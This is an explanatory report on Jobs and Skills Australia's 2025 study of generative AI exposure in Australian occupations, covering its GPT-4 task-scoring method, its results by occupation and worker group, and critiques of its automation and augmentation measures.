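# Jobs and Skills Australia's 2025 study of generative AI and Australian work: what it found

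## What did the study measure, and how?

Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) examines how generative AI might affect every occupation in Australia. It finds that AI could assist with far more of the country's work than it could automate, and that routine clerical and administrative jobs are the most open to automation.

Generative AI, or Gen AI, produces text, images, code or sound on request. Jobs and Skills Australia advises the federal government on the labour market, skills and training. It replaced the National Skills Commission on 16 November 2022, and amendments to its founding Act made it permanent in 2023. The agency is administratively part of the employment department and shares its computing, property and personnel services, but has a legal duty to give ministers independent advice (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025, *Review of the operations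 of the Jobs and Skills Australia Act 2022*).

Jobs and Skills Australia published *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) in three stages. The main report came out on 14 August, and five analysis papers and eight case studies followed on 2 September. The final release, on 30 September, added a sixth paper, on different groups of workers, two more case studies, and the technical notes that explain the methods.

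The main report makes ten recommendations. It calls on the federal government to steer the transition through a national compact with the main groups in the labour market and an independent central body to coordinate the work. It also recommends building digital and AI skills throughout education and training, and regularly publishing data on how the transition is going.

### From exposure to jobs

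The study measures exposure, which is how far current Gen AI could apply to a task or an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it. Exposure can mean automation, where the technology does a task that a person used to do, such as writing and sending a routine reply. It can also mean augmentation, where a person still does the task but uses the technology as a tool, as when a clerk corrects a reply that software drafted.

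Two further steps, adoption and adaptation, come between exposure and any change in employment. Adoption means that workers and firms actually use the technology. Jobs and Skills Australia describes five stages of adoption, from passively receiving AI features in a software update to changing a firm's whole business model. There is also "shadow use", in which workers bring in their own tools, sometimes without their employer's knowledge. Adaptation is the later redesign of jobs and work processes around the technology, and it can create new occupations. The agency compares this to how manufacturers first fitted electricity into their existing factories and only later redesigned the factories to exploit it.

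A high exposure score therefore does not mean that jobs will be lost. People will keep doing some exposed tasks because of regulation, social norms or the value of human contact. The main report gives delivering a legal judgment and communicating sensitive news as examples. Where a firm does save time by adopting Gen AI, the effect on jobs depends on how the saved hours are used. A firm that can sell more or better output may keep all its staff and hire others, while one that cannot needs fewer hours for the same output. Workers might also take some of the saved time as leisure. Separately from the exposure scores, the agency used an economy-wide model to explore how adoption might unfold over the decades.

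Major (2026), who reused the scores in *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, a Reserve Bank of Australia staff note, also warns that exposure does not show whether firms have adopted AI or changed their hiring. Major adds that occupations more exposed to automation tend to be more exposed to augmentation too, so AI could both reduce and increase demand for workers in the same job.

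### How the scoring worked

The project team started from the official task lists in the Australian and New Zealand Standard Classification of Occupations (ANZSCO), which describes each occupation by its tasks. They used version 1.3, from 2013. ANZSCO was updated in 2021 and 2022, and Australia gained a replacement classification in late 2024, but the team kept to the 2013 version because most data on jobs and skills still use its categories.

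The team then asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, two questions about every task. Each question named the occupation and the task and asked for a score from 0 to 1. Jobs and Skills Australia's technical notes include both questions.

For the automation question, GPT-4 was asked to score the task's potential for automation with "GPT Technology", given that the job is in Australia, and to justify the score briefly. GPT-4 had to decide what counts as automation. The augmentation question was more specific. GPT-4 was asked how far Gen AI could change the way people do the task to raise labour productivity or output quality "without reducing the amount of labour required".

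Those last words matter for the study's main finding because they limit augmentation, for scoring purposes, to gains that leave the amount of labour unchanged. In practice, a tool that makes workers faster may or may not reduce the labour needed. The main report accepts that if output stays the same, augmented workers can produce it in fewer hours. A high augmentation score is therefore weak evidence that a job is safe, because the question put to GPT-4 already excluded labour savings.

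A language model can give different answers to the same question. To limit this variation, the team set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to a low value of 0.3. The team also required each answer to consist of a number between 0 and 1 and a justification of no more than 150 characters.

An occupation's automation score is the simple average of its tasks' automation scores, and its augmentation score is calculated the same way. The team also calculated the standard deviation, a measure of spread, because an occupation can combine very exposed tasks with barely exposed ones. Scores of 0.7 and above count as high, 0.5 to 0.7 as medium, 0.25 to 0.5 as low, and under 0.25 as very low. The team then used 2021 Census counts to turn occupation scores into results for the workforce, such as the finding that about 4% of workers are in occupations with high automation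 exposure. They used the same counts to calculate results by gender, industry and region.

Lennox and Dixon (2026) report in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* that the mean scores across the workforce, weighted by employment, are 0.383 for automation and 0.638 for augmentation. Both are economists at the Victoria University centre that built the economy-wide model with Jobs and Skills Australia. They describe the scores as measures of technical potential, not of the probability of adoption.

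It would be easy to read 0.383 as meaning that AI could do 38% of Australia's work. Jobs and Skills Australia rejects that reading. The scores exist to compare tasks and occupations with one another, and they estimate neither the percentage of tasks that AI could automate nor the time it could save. (Lennox and Dixon needed shares of tasks for their own model, and assumed that the scores could stand in for them.)

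The headline finding that augmentation outweighs automation is hard to reconcile with this caution, because it compares answers to two differently worded questions. Both sets of answers run from 0 to 1, but the method doesn't establish that a 0.6 means the same amount of exposure in each. The ranking of occupations on either scale is more reliable than the gap between the scales.

### Child care centre managers, task by task

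The technical notes contain one full worked example, for child care centre managers. ANZSCO lists eight tasks for this occupation, and GPT-4 scored them as follows.

| Task | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Directing and supervising child carers | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Keeping the centre safe for children, staff and visitors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Providing care before and after school, by day and in vacations | 0.2 | 0.4 |
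| Complying with government requirements and standards | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Developing and running programs for children's development | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Liaising with parents | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recruiting staff and coordinating their professional development | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Maintaining records and accounts | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.31** | **0.65** |

The automation scores add up to 2.5, and dividing by eight gives 0.31, which is low. The augmentation scores add up to 5.2 and average 0.65, which is medium. For the task of keeping the centre safe, Jobs and Skills Australia takes the automation score to mean that a person would have to do most of the work in most situations. The augmentation score suggests that Gen AI tools would help that person, for instance with a risk assessment or an analysis of safety data.

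One task strongly affects the result. Without records and accounts, the automation scores of the other seven tasks average 0.26, barely above the very low band. A plain average doesn't weight tasks by time, so which figure describes the job better depends on how much of the week a manager spends on the books.

### Why the team dropped the better-known measure

The team had begun with a different method, which Felten and colleagues published in 2021 for the United States and which several earlier reports on Gen AI and Australian jobs had used. It starts from human abilities rather than tasks. In an online survey, members of the public rated how closely each of several AI applications, such as language modelling and image generation, relates to each of 52 abilities. An occupation's exposure then depends on the abilities it requires. In 2023 Felten and colleagues narrowed the method to language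 modelling and image generation to cover Gen AI.

Jobs and Skills Australia had several objections to the method. The list of AI applications behind it goes back to 2010. It produces a single exposure score, which doesn't show how people would use the technology in the job. The score also rises with language-related abilities, so it can overstate the exposure of occupations that use language at a high level. For example, judges and barristers score higher than legal and court clerks.

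That ranking is a poor guide to which of these jobs software could take over, because a clerk does a good deal of routine processing, while few people would accept a legal judgment from a machine. It is easier to defend as a rough measure of how relevant language models are to a job in any way, since judges and barristers read and write for a living. The agency suggests that Felten's scores may lean towards augmentation. A measure that blends assistance with replacement was of limited use to a study meant to separate them.

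The team turned instead to a 2023 method from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Its researchers, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, had GPT-4 list the tasks in each occupation and score how far generative AI could automate each one. They inferred augmentation from the spread of an occupation's automation scores. If some tasks score high and others low, the technology may take over part of the job and leave a person to do the rest.

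The Australian team replaced the machine-written tasks with the official ANZSCO ones and added the direct question about augmentation. According to Lennox and Dixon, separate scores for automation and augmentation are unusual, as most published indices merge them into one number. The team sent its results to the International Labour Organization, which approved of the official task lists in particular. It also pointed to its newer 2025 method, which includes human ratings.

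Switching measures greatly changes the scores of some occupations. On a scale of 0 to 100, judicial and legal professionals score 92 on Felten's measure and 34 for automation on the team's measure. University lecturers and tutors score 90 and 43.

The choice of exposure measure also affected the results of later research. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) used Jobs and Skills Australia's automation scores to test whether employment had grown more slowly in exposed occupations, and found a small negative relationship. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when the paper used either of two other exposure measures.

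### How far the scores can be trusted

No one has a record of true exposure to check such scores against, and Jobs and Skills Australia acknowledges that data of this kind are rare. The team's main quantitative check used a public website, Will Robots Take My Job, which collects opinions on whether robots could replace people in an occupation. Across occupations, the team's automation scores had a correlation of 0.25 with those opinions. For Felten's scores the correlation was -0.125, so occupations he scored as more exposed drew, if anything, slightly less pessimistic opinions.

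This is a weak check. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship between the scores and the opinions, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. At 0.25, the scores account for about 6% of the variation in opinion. Both sources put keyboard operators and telemarketers near the top, but bank workers score 88 on the website and only 54 on the team's measure. Opinions are also a poor substitute for facts. The website's question covers robots and automation in general, so even a much higher correlation would provide little evidence about Gen AI specifically and none about the augmentation scores.

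The comparison with Felten is also not quite fair, because Felten's scores mix assistance with replacement, and there is no particular reason to expect such a measure to track opinions about replacement. The negative correlation supports the team's view that Felten's scores are a bad guide to automation, but it is much weaker evidence that the team's own scores are a good guide.

The team also took its results to its steering group and a ministerial advisory board. The agency says the results fit what it heard in consultations, where people expected changes in how they work to be more likely than widespread automation. This agreement makes the results more plausible, though expert opinion may rest on the same impressions of the technology that GPT-4 learned from its training text.

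Jobs and Skills Australia acknowledges most of the other weaknesses. The task lists date from 2013, 12 years before the study appeared, and jobs have probably changed since then. The scores assume that everyone uses the technology to its full potential, so actual automation and augmentation will be lower. GPT-4's predictions probably lean towards optimism about the technology because they miss practical obstacles. The scores also do not measure how well Gen AI would do a task or how easily a firm could put it to use.

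Another problem may have the opposite effect from the optimism. The study describes its scores as a picture of current technology, but a language model has information only about tools covered in its training text, and GPT-4 first appeared in 2023. Its information about what Gen AI can do was probably out of date by the time of the study. Jobs and Skills Australia expects exposure to shift as the technology improves. It singles out AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision, as likely to affect structured, routine tasks first.

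The average also gives every task in an occupation equal weight, so a hairdresser's clerical work would count as much as styling hair. To see how much this mattered, the team matched the ANZSCO tasks to the Australian Skills Classification, another official source, which estimates how much time workers spend on each specialist task. It then recalculated the scores, weighting tasks by time, and found no considerable differences.

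The test with time weights helps answer the worry that minor tasks distort the averages, but it doesn't measure how important each task is. Jobs and Skills Australia gives the example of a surgeon. If surgery were the only task that Gen AI could assist, the occupation might still have a low average score, even though surgery is the core of the job. The agency treated the time weights as experimental because they might make the scores look more accurate than the data warranted, and it published the unweighted scores.

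## Which jobs could AI take over, and which could it assist?

About 4% of Australian workers are in occupations with high exposure to automation, 17% are in occupations with medium exposure, and 79% are in occupations with low or very low exposure. Exposure to augmentation is much higher, with 31% of workers in high-exposure occupations, 56% in medium, and 13% in low or very low. Jobs and Skills Australia combined the two results in a table that shows the percentage of workers at each pairing of automation and augmentation exposure.

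| | High augmentation | Medium augmentation | Low or very low augmentation | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| **Medium automation** | 12% | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| **Low or very low automation** | 17% | 49% | 13% | 79% |
| **All workers** | 31% | 56% | 13% | 100% |

The largest group, with 49% of workers, has low exposure to automation and medium exposure to augmentation. It includes sales assistants, registered nurses, primary school teachers and electricians. The agency expects these jobs to change rather than be disrupted, because generative AI could not automate most of their tasks but could help with some of them. The 17% with low exposure to automation and high exposure to augmentation include office managers and retail managers. The 13% with little exposure to either include aged and disabled carers, waiters and commercial cleaners.

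Almost nobody works in an occupation that AI could automate to a medium or high degree but could barely assist. The two cells for such occupations, in the column for low or very low augmentation, both show 0%. The jobs that AI might take over are therefore also jobs that it might help people do, and we can't tell from the scores alone which will happen.

The 21% with medium or high automation exposure is a share of workers, the sum of the 17% and the 4% in the table, although the main report calls it a share of "occupations". The share of occupations is probably a little smaller. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations ranks retail managers among the most exposed fifth of occupations, although their automation score is in the low band. If that ranking is right, fewer than a fifth of occupations can have medium or high scores.

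The main report also refers to 998 occupations at the four-digit level of ANZSCO, which the agency used for its published scores, but that number looks wrong. *What Jobs Will AI Replace in Australia?*, an article on the commercial workplace-advice site FairWorkMate that reuses the agency's data, counts 357 scored occupations at this level. The department's analysis covers 355, after leaving out defence occupations and a few without scores. The 998 may be a count of the narrower six-digit occupations that make up the four-digit groups.

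### The most and least automatable occupations

Only ten occupations reach the high band for automation. The table lists them with their scores out of 100 and the agency's 2025 employment estimates, as reproduced by FairWorkMate and rounded here to the nearest hundred.

| Occupation | Workers | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard Operators | 46,300 | 81 | 76 |
| Telemarketers | 5,300 | 81 | 76 |
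| Filing and Registry Clerks | 17,900 | 76 | 74 |
| Human Resource Clerks | 23,500 | 76 | 73 |
| Call or Contact Centre Workers | 32,200 | 75 | 73 |
| Tourism and Travel Advisers | 21,900 | 73 | 75 |
| General Clerks | 297,900 | 71 | 68 |
| Accounting Clerks | 138,700 | 71 | 74 |
| Betting Clerks | 2,300 | 71 | 69 |
| Survey Interviewers | 1,400 | 71 | 64 |

Together these occupations employ about 587,000 people, which fits the study's figure of 4% in a workforce of more than 14 million. Half of these workers are general clerks and nearly a quarter are accounting clerks. The occupations with the highest scores, such as telemarketing, are small by comparison.

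Bookkeepers and payroll clerks fall just short of the high band for automation, with scores of 69 and 68. Receptionists and bank workers (54) are in the medium band, as are some well-paid professionals, including software and applications programmers (63), economists (59) and accountants (54).

At the low end, domestic cleaners, concreters, handypersons, and meat boners and slaughterers score 10. Plumbers score 15 and electricians 16. Solicitors score 34, much closer to primary school teachers (32) and registered nurses (30) than to the clerks in the same law firms.

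### Routine, skill level and industry

The most automatable jobs consist largely of routine work with information, such as entering data, keeping records, processing forms or holding scripted conversations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations classified occupations as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, and found that routine cognitive jobs had the highest automation scores. Manual jobs mostly have low scores, though delivery drivers score above average.

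According to Jobs and Skills Australia, Gen AI could now do a large part of many clerical tasks that earlier automation did not affect. Trades and cleaning score low because Gen AI only produces text, images, code and sound. The agency expects its scores to change if firms combine Gen AI with robotics.

Automation exposure is highest at ANZSCO skill level 4, which includes several kinds of clerical work. Level 4 is the second-lowest of five skill levels, although the main report calls these occupations "middle-skill". Augmentation exposure is greatest at the two highest levels, 1 and 2, where more of the work depends on specialist knowledge or technical skill. Professional work often includes routine administration, and higher-skilled jobs also have a good deal of medium automation exposure. The agency reads this as a sign that people in these jobs could find new efficiencies.

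Industries that deal mainly in information are more exposed to augmentation. An industry's exposure is the average score of its workers' occupations, so this result largely follows from the results by occupation. A general clerk at a building company gets the same score as one at an insurer, even if their work differs. Construction looks less exposed than insurance because clerks make up less of its workforce.

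Jobs and Skills Australia also compared industries by the percentage of job advertisements and online worker profiles that list AI skills. The percentages are generally low, and are highest in information, media and telecommunications. They measure the demand for and supply of AI skills, not how much of the work AI could do.

### Does augmentation outweigh automation?

In a September 2025 speech (Treasury, 2025), assistant minister Andrew Leigh cited the agency's headline estimate that nearly nine in ten current jobs are more exposed to augmentation than to "full automation". According to FairWorkMate, 84% of employment has a clearly higher score for augmentation than for automation.

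Leigh's wording goes further than the study's scores support, since none of them measures the full automation of a job. Even a simpler comparison of the automation and augmentation scores is problematic, because GPT-4 answered different questions for the two scales. Some of the augmentation scores are also a reason to doubt that comparison.

Wall and floor tilers score 63 for augmentation, the same as primary school teachers and slightly more than solicitors (61), although teachers and solicitors spend much more of their time reading, writing and explaining. Gen AI could help a tiler write a quote or work out quantities, but it is hard to see why it would help a tiler more than a solicitor. GPT-4 may have given a moderate augmentation score to almost any task; even domestic cleaners score 42. In that case, part of the gap between the two scales comes from a high baseline for augmentation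 and does not reflect what the technology can do.

The headline finding also does not hold for many of the jobs that people worry about most. Of the 15 occupations with the highest automation scores, eight score higher for automation than for augmentation, including general clerks, by far the largest of the 15. The differences are small, at most seven points, and it is again doubtful whether the two scales can be compared. But anyone who relies on that comparison for the whole workforce also has to accept it for clerks.

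Jobs and Skills Australia's main report finds greater potential for automation in routine clerical and administrative roles. Barney Glover, the commissioner who heads the agency, said that AI could displace people in some jobs, "particularly administrative and clerical roles", according to Information Age's *Aussie jobs most vulnerable to AI outlined in govt study* (2025). The study's headline finding describes the average worker, so it may not apply to clerks.

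#### How much depends on the cut-offs

The cut-offs between the bands are conventions, and the 4% figure is very sensitive to one of them. General clerks and accounting clerks both score 71, just above the high band's cut-off of 70. With a cut-off of 72, they would drop out along with betting clerks and survey interviewers, leaving about 147,000 people in the high band, or roughly 1% of workers. With a cut-off of 67, bookkeepers, payroll clerks and three other occupations would join the band, adding at least 205,000 people.

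None of these figures is the correct one. GPT-4's scores are too imprecise for a difference of one or two points to mean much, so the 4% is best read as a small percentage, mostly clerks.

Averaging causes a different problem, because an occupation can average below 50 even if part of the job is seriously exposed to automation. The agency takes the 49% cell to mean that AI could not automate most of the tasks in those occupations. But an imaginary occupation with two tasks scoring 90 for automation and three scoring 20 would average 48, which is low, even though AI could do nearly all of two tasks. If the employer created the job for those two tasks, the job could be at risk despite its low average.

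The spread of task scores within an occupation can reveal such cases, but the workforce shares are based only on each occupation's average score. The agency's test, which weighted tasks by time, gives more reason to trust the national figures than the figures for any particular job.

#### Fewer workers with better tools

AI may reduce the number of jobs even when it only assists workers. Suppose ten bookkeepers get a tool that lets each of them do 25% more work. If the firm has no extra work to give them, eight could do the work of ten, and the other two could lose their jobs.

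The study's instructions to GPT-4 for scoring augmentation excluded cases where augmentation displaces labour. Its economy-wide model uses the opposite assumption, that all the time Gen AI saves displaces labour from its original use.

Lennox and Dixon also show that some occupations can lose jobs even when AI assists with more tasks than it automates. In their long-run model, people can do a task unaided or with AI, or firms can automate it. Employment falls in clerical, administrative and sales occupations.

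Jobs and Skills Australia reasonably argues that saving time need not eliminate jobs. Where there is unmet demand, as in many services, better tools may let workers serve more people, and demand for those workers may rise. Overstretched staff may stop working overtime. The agency also asks readers to remember the individuals behind the national totals, but warns against assuming that the problems of the most exposed occupations will spread to all the others.

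For these reasons, the exposure scores are not a good basis for predicting mass job losses or for reassurance that jobs are safe. Whether a bookkeeper's employer has more work to offer depends on the employer's market, and GPT-4 scored the tasks without information about that market.

Public criticism of the study focused mainly on matters other than its scores. Information Age reported that business groups, including the Business Council of Australia, objected in a joint statement to the recommendation that government steer the transition, saying this would add bureaucracy. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations considers the method behind the scores robust and defensible, but calls any measure of future exposure to automation "inherently speculative and imprecise".

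### Do scores from GPT-4 still hold?

By July 2026 the department was warning that the scores reflect an earlier generation of language models. It said this would affect its own research only if AI had improved unevenly, because that research depends on how occupations rank. If every score rose by the same amount, clerks would still score far above concreters.

The workforce shares lack this protection because they depend on fixed cut-offs. If every score rose by ten points, bookkeepers, payroll clerks and programmers would move into the high band for automation. Those three occupations alone employ about 327,000 people, more than half the number now in the band.

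AI has improved far more than a small adjustment would allow for. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% when run at high effort.

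That result can't be converted into exposure scores. The index covers projects that freelancers can do remotely, so it doesn't apply to nursing or tiling. Freelance projects are also unlike the small jobs a clerk does for colleagues during the week. But the index tests finished work, which is a stricter standard than GPT-4's estimate of what AI could do with a task. The scores for professional work on a computer, such as the 63 for programmers and the 54 for accountants, are now more likely to be too low than too high.

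The ranking may have shifted too. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations compared the agency's scores with a measure that Anthropic researchers built from records of how people use Claude, with extra weight for automated use. Keyboard operators and call centre workers are in the top five on both. The agency's top five also includes telemarketers, filing clerks and human resource clerks, while Anthropic's includes sales representatives, programmers and computer support technicians.

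That difference is only weak evidence that technical jobs have become relatively more exposed. The Anthropic measure covers one company's products, which programmers adopted early. More than half of occupations score zero on it, which reflects both what Claude can do and what jobs its users have.

The International Labour Organization, whose 2023 method the Australian team adapted, has revised its own exposure index. For the 2025 version, its researchers collected people's ratings of how far AI could automate a sample of tasks, then gave a language model the relevant ratings to use when scoring tasks. Clerical jobs were still the most exposed, but some highly digital professional and technical jobs moved up.

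The revision addresses one weakness of the Australian scores, their reliance on a language model's unaided judgment. The revised scores can still become outdated, because people's ratings also reflect the AI they know at the time. Jobs and Skills Australia says a future study could take the same approach with ratings from Australian workers.

Jobs and Skills Australia expected AI agents to be much more likely to automate tasks that are structured, predictable and low-risk. For more complex work, the people it consulted thought humans would still have to make decisions, exercise judgment, supply context and take responsibility. The agency also thought agents could extend augmentation, as workers spent more of their time managing them.

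The freelance results weaken part of that forecast. Freelance projects often leave decisions to the professional, yet Claude Fable 5.2 produced work at least as good as the professional's on about four in ten of the projects in the index. The point about responsibility is harder to test by comparing finished work. An accountant's client may want a qualified person to answer for the figures even when software has prepared them correctly, and such a comparison cannot show how many accountants would keep their jobs for that reason.

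## Which workers are most exposed?

Women are overrepresented in the jobs that generative AI could most easily automate, although their average exposure is only slightly higher than men's. Young workers and people outside the major cities are less likely to have jobs that AI has more potential to augment.

The results for each group depend on which occupations its members work in, which Jobs and Skills Australia identified from Census and tax records. They therefore miss any differences between people in the same occupation. Two general clerks get the same scores even if one enters data all day and the other handles difficult complaints. If employers tend to give women the data entry, the scores won't reflect it. The agency warns that women, First Nations people, people with disability and others more likely to face disadvantage at work may feel the effects earlier or more severely.

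General clerks, the largest of the highly automatable occupations, make up 3.7% of employed women, 3.1% of workers with disability, 2.6% of workers aged 55 or over and 2.5% of First Nations workers. General clerks are about 2% of all workers in the agency's 2025 estimates, so all four groups seem to be overrepresented, especially women. The group figures are older than the 2025 estimates, so a gap of half a percentage point may mean little.

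### Women and men

In its main report, Jobs and Skills Australia describes women as "marginally more exposed" than men to both automation and augmentation, and finds that they are overrepresented in highly automatable roles. Women can be overrepresented in these roles and have only slightly higher average exposure because the roles are a small part of the workforce. For example, general clerks score about 33 points above the workforce average for automation. If the share of women working as general clerks were three percentage points higher than the share of men, and everyone else had a job with the average score, women's average would be only about one point higher than men's.

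Most women do not work in those jobs. The ten most common occupations for women employ about 29% of them, and only general clerks have high exposure to automation. Receptionists, at 2.6% of employed women, have medium exposure. The other eight, which include sales assistants, registered nurses, carers and teachers, have low or very low exposure. The agency sees an opportunity in care work, where AI tools could help overstretched staff meet demand.

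According to the main report, women also tend to move from moderately augmentable jobs into highly automatable ones, which would reinforce their exposure. A sales assistant who becomes a general clerk would be an example. The report doesn't give a figure for how many women do this, and "moderately augmentable" could describe more than half the workforce. General clerks also have a medium augmentation score. A better test would compare the automation scores of women's old and new jobs, and count moves out of clerical work as well as into it.

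Exposure also doesn't always harm workers. *The impact of AI exposure on labour market outcomes and well-being* (2025) uses a survey that followed Australians from 2002 to 2022, and finds that AI exposure appears to have increased employment and wages for women, and working hours for older workers. But exposed workers were less satisfied with their job security. Nearly all of that period came before generative AI was widely used, so the results are weak evidence of how the newer tools will affect workers.

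### Younger and older workers

Jobs and Skills Australia's paper on different groups of workers compares average automation scores only for women and men. For other groups, it lists the most common jobs and gives the percentage of workers in occupations with higher augmentation potential. It also gives the percentage in occupations with lower mobility, where workers come and go less often or move on to a narrower range of jobs.

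| Group | In higher-augmentation occupations | In lower-mobility occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% | 15% |
| Men | 46% | 19% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 27% | 10% |
| First Nations | 42% | 16% |
| Culturally and linguistically diverse | 52% | 17% |
| Major cities | 57% | 17% |
| Inner regional | 45% | 17% |
| Outer regional | 42% | 19% |
| Remote | 43% | 21% |
| Very remote | 42% | 18% |

The agency classed occupations as "higher" if they scored above an average, so registered nurses count as higher even though their augmentation score is in the medium band. This makes some differences look larger than they are. Women's percentage in the table is 16 points above men's, yet the same paper describes their exposure to augmentation as similar. Large occupations such as nursing and primary teaching can change a group's percentage a lot even if they score only slightly above the average.

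The low figure for young workers reflects the jobs they do. Nearly 15% of workers aged 15 to 24 are sales assistants, and many others are kitchenhands, waiters or baristas. None of their ten most common occupations has high exposure to automation. Checkout operators and receptionists, who together make up 5.4% of young workers, have medium exposure. General clerks are not among the ten, so they make up at most 1.8% of young workers.

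People leave many of these jobs in their twenties. A student who works at a checkout while training as an accountant counts as a checkout operator, but the exposure score for checkout operators is a poor guide to that student's prospects.

The evidence on older workers is more limited and mixed. According to the agency's summary of its labour-market paper, they are more likely to be in jobs with high augmentation potential, and only a few are at risk of automation. Yet the main report lists older workers among the groups that may face disproportionate risks, because of the jobs they hold and gaps in digital access. The figure for general clerks only slightly supports the claim about their jobs.

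The evidence on digital access is only partly about workers. People over 75 score far below the national average for digital ability on the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, but most of them have retired. A more relevant 2024 survey of white-collar workers by Fusion Digital Agency found that 75% of those aged 58 or over used AI, compared with 90% of those aged 27 to 42.

### Cities and regions

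In the major cities, 57% of workers are in higher-augmentation occupations, compared with 45% in inner regional areas and 42% to 43% further out. Livestock farming is the most common occupation in remote and very remote areas, followed by drilling and mining. Truck driving and metal fitting are also in the top ten.

Remote areas appear to have fewer of the jobs that AI could assist most, but they are not obviously better protected from automation. General clerks make up 2.3% of their workers, close to the national figure. Remote areas may still have fewer of the other highly automatable jobs, such as call centre work.

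The University of Sydney's *The wired belt where AI could reshape Australian politics* combines three measures of occupational exposure into an index for all 150 federal electorates. It also suggests that AI's effects may be greatest in cities, particularly in educated, professional electorates. This supports the regional pattern, but it isn't a fully independent check because the index also uses the mix of occupations in each place. It doesn't measure whether an accountant in Sydney has better tools or a more adaptable employer than one in Dubbo. The index also combines automation with augmentation, so a high score doesn't show which a city should expect.

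### First Nations workers and people with disability

General clerk is the third most common occupation among First Nations workers, after sales assistant and aged and disabled carer. Most of the other common jobs, including truck driving and child care, have low or very low exposure to automation. Access to technology may matter more than exposure scores. First Nations people score 7.5 points lower than other Australians on the digital inclusion index, and in remote areas the gap is 21.6 points.

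Task scores also can't measure some effects of AI. About 19,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people earn income from visual art, and Jobs and Skills Australia warns that generative AI could reduce artists' earnings by mass-producing inauthentic Indigenous-style work. An artist could lose sales even if AI does none of their tasks.

AI may affect whether people with disability get a job at all. Only 53% of working-age Australians with disability are in the labour force, compared with 84% of those without. AI can make work more accessible, for instance by helping people with communication difficulties, though people told the agency that AI captions are often too poor to use. It can also exclude people from work. In one case reported to a parliamentary inquiry, women with disability lost points in a video interview because software assessed their facial expressions.

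### Which workers have somewhere else to go?

The risk to a worker depends partly on what other jobs are available. About 15% of Australian workers change roles each year. Jobs and Skills Australia used tax records to study which occupations workers moved into in 2022–23 and whether those occupations are also exposed to automation.

Jobs and Skills Australia calculated a mobility index for each occupation by putting three measures on a common scale and averaging them. Churn is the number of people entering and leaving, divided by twice the number employed. Diversity is the number of different occupations that leavers go to. Entropy measures how evenly leavers spread across those occupations, so it is low if nearly everyone goes to the same one.

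It then calculated a "pathway score", which combines an occupation's own exposure with the exposure of the jobs its workers move into:

Pathway score = 0.6 × own score + 0.4 × average score of destinations

The average gives more weight to the jobs people move to more often. Suppose an occupation scores 40 for automation, but the people who leave it go to jobs that average 65. Its pathway score is 60% of 40 plus 40% of 65, or 50, so the occupation looks more exposed once those jobs are included.

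The agency found 76 occupations with low mobility and high pathway scores for automation. It considers these more vulnerable because their workers have few other jobs to move to, and the usual moves are to jobs that are also exposed. The 76 include telemarketers and keyboard operators, but also librarians, architects and electronics engineers.

Of the 76 occupations, 66 usually lead to jobs that the main report describes as "not expected to grow over the next decade". Growth here is measured against a baseline, the agency's existing employment projections. The agency's economy-wide model compares that baseline with employment in 2035 if firms fully adopt generative AI, and an occupation counts as growing only if full adoption would raise its employment at least 0.5% above the baseline. An occupation that grew by 20% in both cases would therefore not count as growing, and a table in the report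 would list it under "declining jobs". The jobs that these 66 occupations usually lead to gain little or nothing from AI in this one scenario, but they could still grow over the decade.

For 48 of the 66 occupations, including telemarketers and librarians, the job workers usually move to is also less similar to their old one or requires less skill. Workers in the other 18, which include authors and interior designers, usually move to similar work at an equal or higher skill level. Retraining would probably be a bigger task for the first group.

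#### What the mobility index can't show

The index only records how people moved, so it doesn't measure how easily they could have moved. An occupation may lose few workers because the jobs are good, and those workers might find other jobs quickly if they had to. The records also cover a single year, before generative AI was widely used at work.

Another problem with the pathway score is that it gives destinations a weight of 0.4 in every occupation, whether nearly everyone stays or a third of the workers leave each year. The agency acknowledges that the right weight may differ between occupations, and that changing it moves some of them to another category. The agency also matched exposure scores for detailed occupations with mobility data for broader groups of occupations, which may hide differences within a group. It calls the method and the results preliminary.

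The results for women depend heavily on how occupations are classified. In Jobs and Skills Australia's data, women are more likely than men to work in occupations that combine higher augmentation potential with lower mobility (11% compared with 8%), but less likely to work in lower-mobility occupations overall (15% compared with 19%). The agency's technical notes describe women as concentrated in "augmentable but less mobile occupations", which fits the first comparison better than the second.

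The agency also seems to have classified two of the largest occupations inconsistently. The technical notes give registered nurses and general clerks as examples of lower mobility, while the paper on groups of workers puts both in the higher-mobility category. Together they employ 7.7% of women. If both belong in the lower category, the figure for women rises from 15% to about 23%. The figure for men would rise much less, because women hold most of these jobs. So it isn't clear from the study whether women or men have fewer options for moving to other occupations.

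### Is AI reducing entry-level jobs?

Entry-level workers could be especially exposed, because employers often give them the routine tasks that generative AI does well. To look for an effect, Jobs and Skills Australia searched online job advertisements from 2018 to June 2025. It counted an advertisement as entry-level if it contained a keyword such as "junior", "graduate", "apprentice", "trainee", "no experience needed" or "training provided". It calculated the percentage of each year's advertisements that were entry-level, for the whole market and by occupation and industry.

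The percentage fell during the pandemic and rose as the economy recovered. After 2022 it slipped slightly in most occupations and industries, but overall it stayed fairly stable. It declined in some of the occupations most exposed to automation but not in others. The agency concluded that little evidence so far showed AI affecting entry-level demand.

The data support that conclusion but not the main report's stronger heading, which states that the number of entry-level roles hasn't declined. The analysis measures the entry-level share of advertisements, not the number of jobs. If advertisements fell from 1,000 to 800 and the entry-level share stayed at 30%, there would be 60 fewer openings for beginners.

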